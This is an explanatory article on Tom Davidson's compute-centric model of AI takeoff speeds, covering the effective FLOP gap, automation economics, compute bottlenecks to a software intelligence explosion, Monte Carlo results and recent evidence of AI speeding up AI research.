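The halving also matters for what happens once AI does all the software research. If 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the field's cumulative research, and r is more than 1, software becomes more than twice as efficient, so the same chips can run more than 2,000 AI researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but more than twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes less than a year. Each later doubling is faster still, even with no new chips. If r is less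 than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Davidson's value of 1.25 is only slightly above 1, and the range he used when he varied his inputs, 0.8 to 5, includes both cases. This reasoning leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

### Eight years with no help from AI

A simple calculation now gives the length of takeoff if nobody uses AI to speed up research or the economy. Once the largest run has taken as big a share of the world's chips as it can, growth comes from the other sources:

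| Source of growth after wake-up | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| World spending on chips | 22% |
| Software | 31% |
| FLOP per dollar, averaged over the first eight years | about 40% |
| Total | about 93%, or 0.4 OOMs a year |

The 40% for hardware follows from the slow rise in cumulative research worked out above. In Davidson's best guess the gap is 4 OOMs, and the rising share of chips covers 1 of them. The other sources must cover the remaining 3:

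3 OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs a year = 7.5 years

Davidson rounded this to 8 years, an average of about 0.5 OOMs a year. Confusing 72% with 110% doesn't change this estimate, because the share adds its single OOM within the first two or three years at either rate, and the other 3 OOMs still take 7.5 years. It does affect the initial speed of takeoff, which Davidson put at about 0.7 OOMs a year. That fits a rate of 72%, but if the share tripled every year, the speed would be nearly 0.9.

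Halving the gap cuts takeoff time by more than half, because there is less distance to cover and the average speed is higher. If the gap is 2 OOMs, the rising share of chips can cover about half of it, and Davidson estimated that crossing it would take two to three years.

### What partial automation adds

In reality, people would put these systems to work, including on AI research. Davidson modelled this with a standard approach from the economics of automation, which treats the economy, or a research field, as a large set of tasks that either people or machines perform. A "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) formula combines the work on all the tasks into total output. The number rho in this formula sets how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others.

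Imagine a laboratory with 100 equally important tasks and 100 people, one on each. AI takes over 50 of the tasks. The people who did them move to the other 50, which now have two people each. If AI merely keeps pace on its own tasks, so that every task gets twice as much work as before, the laboratory produces twice as much. In general, if AI does a share x of the tasks and keeps pace with people, output rises by a factor of

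1 ÷ (1 − x)

AI could do much more than keep pace, because adding copies is easier than hiring people. The extra work helps less and less, however, since the laboratory still needs the tasks that only people can do. With unlimited AI on the automated tasks, the formula gives an upper limit of

1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−rho))

The upper limit follows from how CES combines work across tasks. It raises the work on each task to the power rho, averages the results, then raises that average to the power 1/rho. When rho is negative, a task with unlimited work adds nothing to the average, which leaves only the share 1 − x that people still do. The "1" in the exponent comes from people moving onto those remaining tasks, and the rest comes from unlimited AI on the others. Davidson's best guess for rho was −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

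| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI keeps pace with people | Output with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

At the start of takeoff, even unlimited AI couldn't quite double output, but at three-quarters automation it might multiply output by 64. Most of the gain comes late because each newly automated task frees people to work on the shrinking list of tasks that AI can't do.

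The upper limit is very sensitive to rho, which Davidson chose using evidence he called only weakly relevant. At 75% automation, a rho of −1 would lower the limit from 64 to 16, and a rho of −0.25 would raise it to 1,024. The lower figure, 4, doesn't depend on rho.

Where a research field falls between these limits depends on how much AI works in it. Davidson assumed that after wake-up the share of the world's compute running AI software researchers would quickly rise to about 20%. The *Takeoff speeds report* also assumes that each AGI researcher would produce about 60 times as much as a person: a factor of 10 for thinking faster, 3 for not needing sleep or leisure, and 2 for better motivation. These are rough guesses, and they push research towards the upper limit.

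Evidence on the actual speed-up is still poor. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in July that there had been many credible claims over the previous year of AI speeding up algorithmic progress, but that it was hard to tell by how much. Most benchmarks of AI research have no human score for comparison, or only one based on 8 or 40 hours of work. Their problems are often too simple to show whether AI can improve the highly tuned algorithms that leading developers use.

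### Things that more thinking can't replace

Laboratories and factories also need equipment. In the full model, machines and other physical capital do a fixed share of the tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. This limits output even when AI can do every cognitive task.

If equipment does half of all tasks and rho is −0.5, unlimited AI on the other half multiplies output by at most 4. The limit was 8 in the laboratory with 100 tasks, because people could leave the automated tasks and double the labor on the rest. A machine tool can't switch tasks that way. Going beyond the limit requires building more equipment or inventing something better.

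Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would raise world output about 6-fold and hardware research about 100-fold. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives about 4-fold for world output, the same as in the example. Hardware research can rise much further partly because it depends less on equipment. Davidson assigned equipment 30% of the work in chip research and 50% in the economy as a whole. In software research, the fixed input is computing power for experiments.

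He also used a simpler version of the model, without these bottlenecks, to estimate when AI would start to matter more than rising human investment. In that version, AI's contribution to the growth of research effort is the share of tasks it does multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and AI does a quarter of the tasks, AI adds 25 percentage points of growth, which equals the 25% he expected from hiring more software researchers. The threshold is also about a quarter of tasks for hardware research, and about 45% for spending on chips. He thought the software threshold might be closer to 35% with bottlenecks.

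By these estimates, human investment would still drive most of the progress when AI can do 20% of research tasks. But Davidson assumed that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so AI that could do 20% of tasks across the economy might already do 40% of research tasks.

### How the simulation runs

These loops feed into one another, and Davidson knew of no simple formula for the combined result. He used the Full Takeoff Model, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents as a combination of Bio Anchors with earlier economic models of automation, including one by Aghion, Jones and Jones. The simulation moves forward in short steps of time and repeats the same calculation in each:

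1. Multiply software, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Find the share of tasks that AI trained with this much compute can do, and check that there is enough compute to run the copies.
3. Divide people, equipment and AI between producing goods, improving chips and improving software.
4. Work out how much the economy, the chips and the software improve as a result, and start again with the new values.

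The effects of human investment and automation multiply. If investment doubles the resources for hardware research and automation doubles what those resources achieve, the combined effect is four times as large. Automation also makes the economy grow faster, which increases spending on chips. If it raises economic growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster. Davidson considered this assumption cautious, because high demand for chips would probably lead people to direct extra AI to making them.

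Better software works on every existing chip immediately, but a better chip design helps only once manufacturers have produced the new chips. The model therefore tracks the stock of chips as well as yearly production, and it can include a delay between design and manufacture. It includes no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and doing it.

### From twelve years to five

Automation made takeoff about 2.5 times as fast in the simulations. A much simpler model, in a footnote on Open Philanthropy's page, gives the same number. Let u be the share of the journey to full automation that remains. Progress has a constant speed of 1 without automation and a speed of 1/u with it, so automation doubles the speed by the halfway point and makes it ten times as high when a tenth remains. Takeoff starts with 20% of tasks automated, so u is 0.8. The rest of the journey takes 0.8 units of time without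 automation and 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 with it, which makes takeoff 0.8 ÷ 0.32 = 2.5 times as fast.

Davidson called the agreement striking, but it depends on the choice of speed. If the speed is 1/uᵏ, covering the whole distance from 1 to 0 takes 1/(k + 1) of the time it would take without automation:

time = ∫₀¹ uᵏ du = 1/(k + 1)

For values of k from 1 to 3, automation therefore makes the whole journey 2 to 4 times as fast. If the starting value is 0.8 instead, the journey is 2.5 times as fast when k is 1, 4.7 times when k is 2 and 7.8 times when k is 3.

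These values of k correspond to the CES limits. If u is the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, the gain is 1/u when AI only keeps pace with people and 1/u³ with unlimited AI. The footnote's model matches the simulation only at the cautious end, even though Davidson expected large numbers of AIs to work on research. The match at 2.5 is partly a coincidence, because the simulation includes things that hold the speed down, such as research that gets harder as it advances and the need for equipment, which the simple model leaves out. The simple model does show why most of the time saved by automation comes near the end, when few tasks remain.

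Davidson's estimates for a gap of 4 OOMs were as follows:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | about 8 years | 0.5 OOMs a year |
| Full Takeoff Model without automation | about 12 years | 0.33 OOMs a year |
| Full Takeoff Model with automation | about 5 years | 0.8 OOMs a year |

Without automation, the full model gives a longer estimate than the simple calculation because it adds obstacles. New chips join a stock of older ones, returns to research fall as technology nears its limits, and researchers get in one another's way, so doubling their number less than doubles their progress. Within the full model, automation shortens the estimate by seven years, from 12 to 5. Davidson's short table of results lists the simple calculation's 8-year estimate and the full model's 5-year one but leaves out the 12-year one, which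 makes the reduction look like three years.

The five-year figure uses his single best guess for every input, unlike the three-year median from the 10,000 varied runs.

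## Could a shortage of computing power stop AI research from speeding up?

The model's forecasts of three and five years end at AGI. Davidson gave a rougher estimate for the next step, from AI that matches human professionals to AI that far surpasses them at nearly every cognitive task, which he called superintelligence. He expected this step to take "probably less than a year" unless people deliberately slowed down.

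His main reason was the sudden supply of research labour. He wrote that AI software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year with people doing the work. A developer that could train AGI would also have the chips to run many copies of it, about 10 trillion by his best guesses, compared with tens of thousands of people working on software for the leading systems. He assumed only that research labour would rise more than tenfold. Ten times the labour might cut a one-year doubling to about five weeks, and because AI doesn't sleep and might think faster than people, he expected the first doubling to take a month or less. The world's stock of chips might also be growing very quickly by then, since AI would have spent years helping to design and make them.

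Davidson cautiously assumed a slower rate than this yearly doubling in his own model, with software for training AGI doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, ten times the labour would give a first doubling in three months, so reaching superintelligence within a year would depend much more on the later doublings coming faster.

He also listed ways the forecast could fail. Software might have become much harder to improve by then. Researchers might have to wait for expensive experiments, or repeat training runs that last for months. If AGI needed less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, developers might not have enough chips to run many copies. He still expected superintelligence within a year, and he thought it more likely than not that software progress would keep getting faster until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude. Researchers now use the term "software intelligence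 explosion" for this ever faster progress, which comes from AI improving its own algorithms without additional chips.

### The condition for an explosion

Software progress can keep speeding itself up only if r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, is greater than 1. Davidson had used 1.25.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out how fast the acceleration would be. Davidson is one of the co-authors. They call the quality of software A and the amount of research labour E:

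growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles E, because the same chips can do twice as much research work. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ ÷ β is greater than 1.

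They took their values from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who had compared progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing in each. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. With Davidson's r of 1.25 and the same λ, each doubling would take 82% as long as the one before, and reaching ten times the speed would take about 23 months. Both calculations start from today's pace, so they leave out the jump in labour that Davidson expected at the start.

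The evidence for these values is weak. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of their three 90% ranges lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates may also be too high, because some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from computing power, which grew rapidly over the same years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count the compute used for experiments as part of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the amount of compute have each roughly tripled every year, which puts the return at about 1, the threshold.

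It is also unclear what A should measure. Software that needs less compute to run allows more copies, while more capable software can take over tasks that only people could do before. Existing estimates of r use the efficiency of training, which doesn't translate directly into a number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two kinds of improvement separately, but its model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

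Davidson continued this work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden then estimated a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The two papers' agreement with the 2023 model isn't independent confirmation, because, according to Davidson and Houlden, both rely heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, and Besiroglu had also supplied the researcher counts behind Davidson's original value of r.

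### A million researchers and the same chips

The main objection is that AI researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and that takes chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and no new chips, most of them would soon be waiting to run experiments. They could design better experiments and waste less compute, but only up to a point. After that, progress would slow, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

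How much a shortage of compute would slow AI research depends on how well research labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose a company has 100 chips per researcher, and researchers become 10% more expensive relative to chips. With an elasticity of 2, the company moves to about 120 chips per researcher. With an elasticity of 0.5, it moves to only about 105, because extra chips are of little use without people to work with them. Economists call two inputs substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

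The elasticity equals 1 ÷ (1 − rho), where rho is the number in the CES formula that Davidson used for automation. If compute and labour have equal weight in that formula and the number of chips stays fixed, research speeds up as follows:

| Increase in research labour | Elasticity 0.71 (rho −0.4) | Elasticity 0.83 (rho −0.2) | Elasticity 1 (rho 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
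| 100 times | 3.9 times | 6 times | 10 times |
| 1 million times | 5.6 times | 24 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 5.7 times | 32 times | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI supported this objection with an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that at this value, an explosion would end before software efficiency had improved tenfold. In his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson agreed that this was the best objection to an explosion but disputed the use of figures from factories.

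Economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, possibly because firms need time to reorganise around a new balance of inputs. Reorganising might take a factory years, but Davidson thought fast-thinking AIs could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

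He also found the limits in the table too low to believe. He thought unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely make AI progress more than 10 times as fast, and probably more than 30 times, because they could improve every part of the process and learn more from small experiments. This led him to a rho between −0.2 and 0. This part of the reply is weak evidence because he chose rho to fit his intuition about the answer. The objection to extrapolating from factories is stronger, but it leaves the true value of rho unknown and doesn't show that it is close to zero.

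The table also shows why Davidson expected compute to matter mainly in the later stages. The three columns are close together with 10 times the labour and spread widely apart only after labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He tentatively put the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That is more demanding than the acceleration he had thought more likely than not in 2023, so the lower figure need not mean that he had changed his mind.

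### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies had responded by using much more of it per employee. The size of that response gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, labour can easily replace compute, and an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough.

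But as models grow, a company may have to run bigger experiments to learn what will work at full size, so cheaper compute may not let it run more of them. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require software progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible.

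The two results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how each company divided its compute, so they assumed that research always used a third as much as training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, every company could afford the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and they warned that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which is nine times as much rather than a third as much. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The higher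 estimate is also doubtful, because adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result if plain compute were the right input.

Davidson had already argued that near-frontier experiments are not essential. Training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous decade, yet algorithms had kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, but only if the improvement didn't come from the growth in training runs.

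Past progress in algorithms may have depended on growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. This may be because some methods are useful only with a lot of compute. As an extreme illustration, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also give a more hopeful explanation for Gundlach's finding. Companies that expected to have more compute every year had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without it, and researchers short of chips might find such algorithms.

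Waiting for training runs to finish could slow progress even if chips were plentiful. Chan and colleagues note that the largest runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how much this would slow an automated laboratory. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way.

### Speed-ups inside AI companies

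Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) points out, so the evidence has to come from AI companies. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to figures quoted by Chan and colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for its research staff for every day of human work. Before June, the agents worked fewer hours than the staff.

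These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measurements and named compute as a limit that might become more important as other limits eased. After the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons that month, the number of chips assigned to training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed chips went to other models, which suggests that chips were already scarce and researchers had experiments waiting.

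Surveys are a more direct way to ask about productivity. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company described in April 2026, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates the real gain at about 1.55 times, meaning that the AI was as useful as having every employee work 1.55 times as fast without it.

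Even a true fourfold gain in labour would speed up AI progress by much less, because the compute for experiments stays the same. Redwood Research uses this rule of thumb:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Making labour four times as fast makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. Algorithms account for roughly two-thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. The exponent relating labour to algorithmic progress is a guess. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress about 1.35 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research thought that labour a little over five times as fast would be enough. If Anthropic's estimate means labour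 working 40 times as fast, the exponent would be only about 0.25, and computing power would limit progress far more than Redwood Research assumes.

Trends in AI's abilities don't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its Capabilities Index, a single scale built from many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That was around the time developers turned to reasoning models, and well before coding agents did much of the developers' work. Anthropic's models improved faster again in 2026, but the size of the change depends heavily on where the faster trend begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the new rate at 1.86 times the old one if the trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it starts with Opus 4.6.

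Cunningham and colleagues used the same index to test whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to speed up by itself. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the return to research is 1, progress speeds up by itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, a gain of about 15% per point. Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if productivity rose fourfold over that period, which they think is very likely an overestimate, the gain is only about 9% per point. With Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 in place of four, it is less than 3%.

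By this estimate, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. The result doesn't contradict the forecasts by Davidson and his co-authors, because they concern the period after AI has taken over all the research. It is also an average over 16 points, of which the later ones probably added more than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

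## What dates and durations did the model give, and what drives them?

With Davidson's best guess for every input, takeoff lasted five years. But he was unsure of nearly all the inputs, and small changes to some of them change the result by years. Epoch therefore ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run gives a date for 20% automation and a date for full automation, and the three-year figure is the median time between them across all the runs.

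### How the 10,000 runs worked

For each input, Davidson set a conservative value (which slows takeoff), a best guess, and an aggressive value (which speeds it up). Half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are log-uniform, so ranges that span equal ratios are equally likely.

For the returns to software research, his best guess was 1.25 and his range ran from 0.8 to 5. On this rule alone, a quarter of the draws would fall between 1.25 and 2.5, another quarter between 2.5 and 5, and none below 0.8. The median draw is still 1.25, but this input can move much further towards a fast takeoff than towards a slow one.

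The training requirement for AGI comes instead from Cotra's probability distribution, with the extra order of magnitude (OOM) that Davidson added. He also cut Cotra's probability that training would take more compute than evolution did, from 10% to 4%.

The inputs are correlated. If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on chips and hardware research usually does too. A high training requirement tends to come with a wide gap between 20% and full automation, because a need for very compute-intensive kinds of training makes it more likely that AI trained with much less compute could do 20% of the work first. A low requirement tends to come with fast-growing investment, since spending starts from a lower base. Davidson thought he had made these correlations too strong, which produces too many extreme results. The fixed ranges have the opposite effect, because no input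 can fall outside them.

When a combination of inputs implied too much automation in 2022, the program redrew every input except the training requirement. Cotra's distribution for that requirement already reflected the fact that AGI did not seem close, so redrawing it would have counted that evidence twice. The redrawing reduced the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which shortened the median takeoff from about five years to about four. The median fell by another year because in some runs AI research is much easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up its own development when takeoff begins.

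### How long takeoff lasted

The table gives the length of takeoff in years, for tasks in the whole economy and for tasks in software and hardware research.

| Percentile of runs | General economy | Software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| 99th | 28 | 30.7 |

Takeoff lasted under ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth. The long runs raise the average to 5.1 years, according to *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page on the model's website. These figures cover only the 89% of runs that reached full automation by 2100. Runs in which AGI is very hard to train tend to have slow takeoffs, so leaving out the other 11% probably makes the figures a little too low.

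Takeoff is longer for research tasks than for cognitive tasks in general because it starts earlier and ends at nearly the same time. In the median results, AI can automate 20% of research tasks in 2036.7 and 20% of all cognitive tasks in 2038.3, where the decimals are fractions of a year. It reaches 100% in 2042.9 and 2043.3, respectively. The research takeoff therefore includes an earlier period when AI has only started to help and progress is still fairly slow. By the time AI can automate 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may already be doing most of the research.

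The fastest runs usually combine a narrow gap with plenty of room to use a larger share of the world's chips. Substantial automation of AI research before takeoff begins also makes these very short takeoffs more likely.

A three-year takeoff can still count as slow under another definition. The results page classes 74% of the runs as slow takeoffs. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that the analysis used Christiano's test, which is based on how suddenly growth in world output speeds up. People who had argued for slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could accept the model's results and still expect AI to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it within a few years.

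Open Philanthropy also published the median time each quantity would take to double as full automation approached:

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

The economy looks normal ten years out. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that the most recent doubling of world output, completed in 2019, took 19 years. Five years out, chips and software improve only slightly faster than at ten, and most of the acceleration comes in the last two years. Davidson warned that world output would probably double more slowly than these figures show, because the model ignores delays in putting AI to work. With realistic delays, economic statistics would give even less warning.

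### When takeoff would happen

Davidson's "three years" was the length of a period that had not yet begun when the model was published in June 2023. The model's median date for full automation was 2043, twenty years after publication, and its median for wake-up, the start of faster investment, was 2036.6. Davidson never claimed that only three years remained, which would have meant full automation in 2026.

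The median dates for 20% and 100% automation are five years apart, although the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. These figures are consistent because the median time between two events need not equal the time between their median dates. Suppose three runs had takeoffs from 2030 to 2031, from 2038 to 2043 and from 2060 to 2063. The median start and end would be 2038 and 2043, five years apart, but the median length would be three years.

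The dates are even more uncertain than the durations. A tenth of the runs reached full automation before 2030 and about a tenth had not reached it by 2100. They also depend heavily on the training requirement, for which Davidson's median was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He knew that others considered this high, so he had the simulations repeated with a median of about 10³¹:

| Result | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
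|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027 |
| Full automation, median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| Full automation, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

Cutting the compute needed to train AGI by a factor of 100,000 brings the median date forward by almost ten years and shortens takeoff by a little over one year. For anyone asking in 2023 how much time was left, the assumed training requirement mattered far more than the length of takeoff.

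The published medians also changed slightly between versions. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for takeoff, probably from a different set of runs. These differences are tiny compared with the spread within either set of runs.

### Ten years earlier than Bio Anchors

With the same distribution of training requirements, Cotra's framework gave a median of 2053 for AGI, ten years later than Davidson's. Cotra's own median of about 2050 was for transformative AI, which Davidson expected to be easier to train than AGI.

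In his best-guess scenario, he attributed about six years of the difference to AI both helping to improve chips and software and increasing economic growth before AGI. Faster growth in the share of world output spent on a single training run accounted for about two more years. Other features of his model, such as obstacles Cotra had left out, made the date somewhat later.

Davidson also allowed for AI that makes up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each problem. OpenAI had found that having a model generate 100 solutions to a maths problem and pick the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time anyone could train AGI, developers would have an enormous number of chips for this. Davidson imagined a system trained with 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI needed. Given enough chips to run 100 billion AGIs, it might do the work of 1 billion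 of them, still far more than all the human researchers in the field could do. He thought this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, or possibly more. Adding it to the best-guess scenario brought the date forward by about five years.

The exchange rate has a large effect, though nobody had measured it at that scale. Generating many answers helps most when good ones are easy to recognise, and in much paid work they aren't.

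### What Davidson believed after adjusting the results

Davidson adjusted the simulated results by eye to account for things the model left out, and he described his probabilities as "massively in flux".

| Percentile | Simulated takeoff, general economy | Davidson's belief, general economy | Davidson's belief, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 2 years |
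| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years | 25 years |

The median hardly changed, but he now gave a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than about four months and a 10% chance that it would last more than twenty years.

He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. In the model, AI always improves steadily with more compute and research, so a very fast takeoff usually requires a narrow gap, but a sudden jump could take AI across a wide gap just as quickly.

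He estimated a roughly 6% chance of a large jump around the human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace arriving at once. The *Takeoff speeds report* shows how he reached this figure. The research group AI Impacts had studied 38 technological trends and found large jumps in 20 of them, or about half. Because the group had gone looking for jumps, he divided by four, which gave 12%. He divided by four again because general intelligence covers many abilities, recent AI progress had been smooth, and a jump need not come just before AGI. He then doubled the resulting 3% after hearing an argument from the AI researcher Nate Soares about how suddenly humans had outstripped chimpanzees. Only the starting figure comes from data. The adjustments are judgments, and dividing by two instead of four at each step would have given about 24%.

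The second adjustment made takeoff about 30% longer. Laboratories would take time to put new AI to work, people whose tasks AI had taken over would need time to move to others, and developers would have to gather data and do other tedious work that the model ignores. A 30% increase raises the model's median from 2.9 years to about 3.8, but the first adjustment, which made a very short takeoff more likely, brings it back to around 3. At the slow end he added more than 30%, putting the 90th percentile at 20 years, whereas a 30% increase would have put it at about 16.

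The adjusted figures assume ordinary testing and gradual release, but none of the estimates account for an unusually large effort to slow AI development out of fear of catastrophe.

Davidson also had evidence for takeoffs much faster or slower than the middle of this range. A simpler model that treats intelligence as a single scale gave 0.5 to 2 years, but it ignores AI's uneven progress across tasks. On the other hand, AI took decades to pass through the human range in chess, Go and checkers, which is a reason to doubt that it could do so across most paid work in under ten years. Davidson offered three possible answers: the range in games includes unpaid amateurs, investment in game-playing AI had grown more slowly, and AI had not helped with the research. These answers are plausible, but they don't remove the difficulty, and he called the subject very important for further work.

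When he announced the draft in January 2023, he gave similar probabilities, along with a set for readers who preferred the lower training requirement. With his own median of 10³⁶ FLOP, he put about 25% on a takeoff of under a year and 50% on one of under three years. With a median of 10³¹ FLOP, he would have put about 40% and 70% on them.

### The inputs that mattered most

To find out which inputs had the most influence, Epoch moved each from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. Davidson ranked them as follows for takeoff speed:

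1. The training requirement for AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. How much researchers get in one another's way.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the general economy.
6. How much the research tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest.
7. How far extra thinking time can replace a larger training run.

The training requirement ranks first because it affects both the size of the gap and how quickly developers cross it. A low requirement limits the gap. It also means the largest training run uses only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, so developers can increase that share quickly.

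The answer depends most on the top two of the seven inputs, and Davidson had the least direct evidence for those two. None of the seven is a growth rate for human spending on chips or research, although he estimated several such rates in detail, so more work on chip factories or research budgets would not have narrowed the forecast much.

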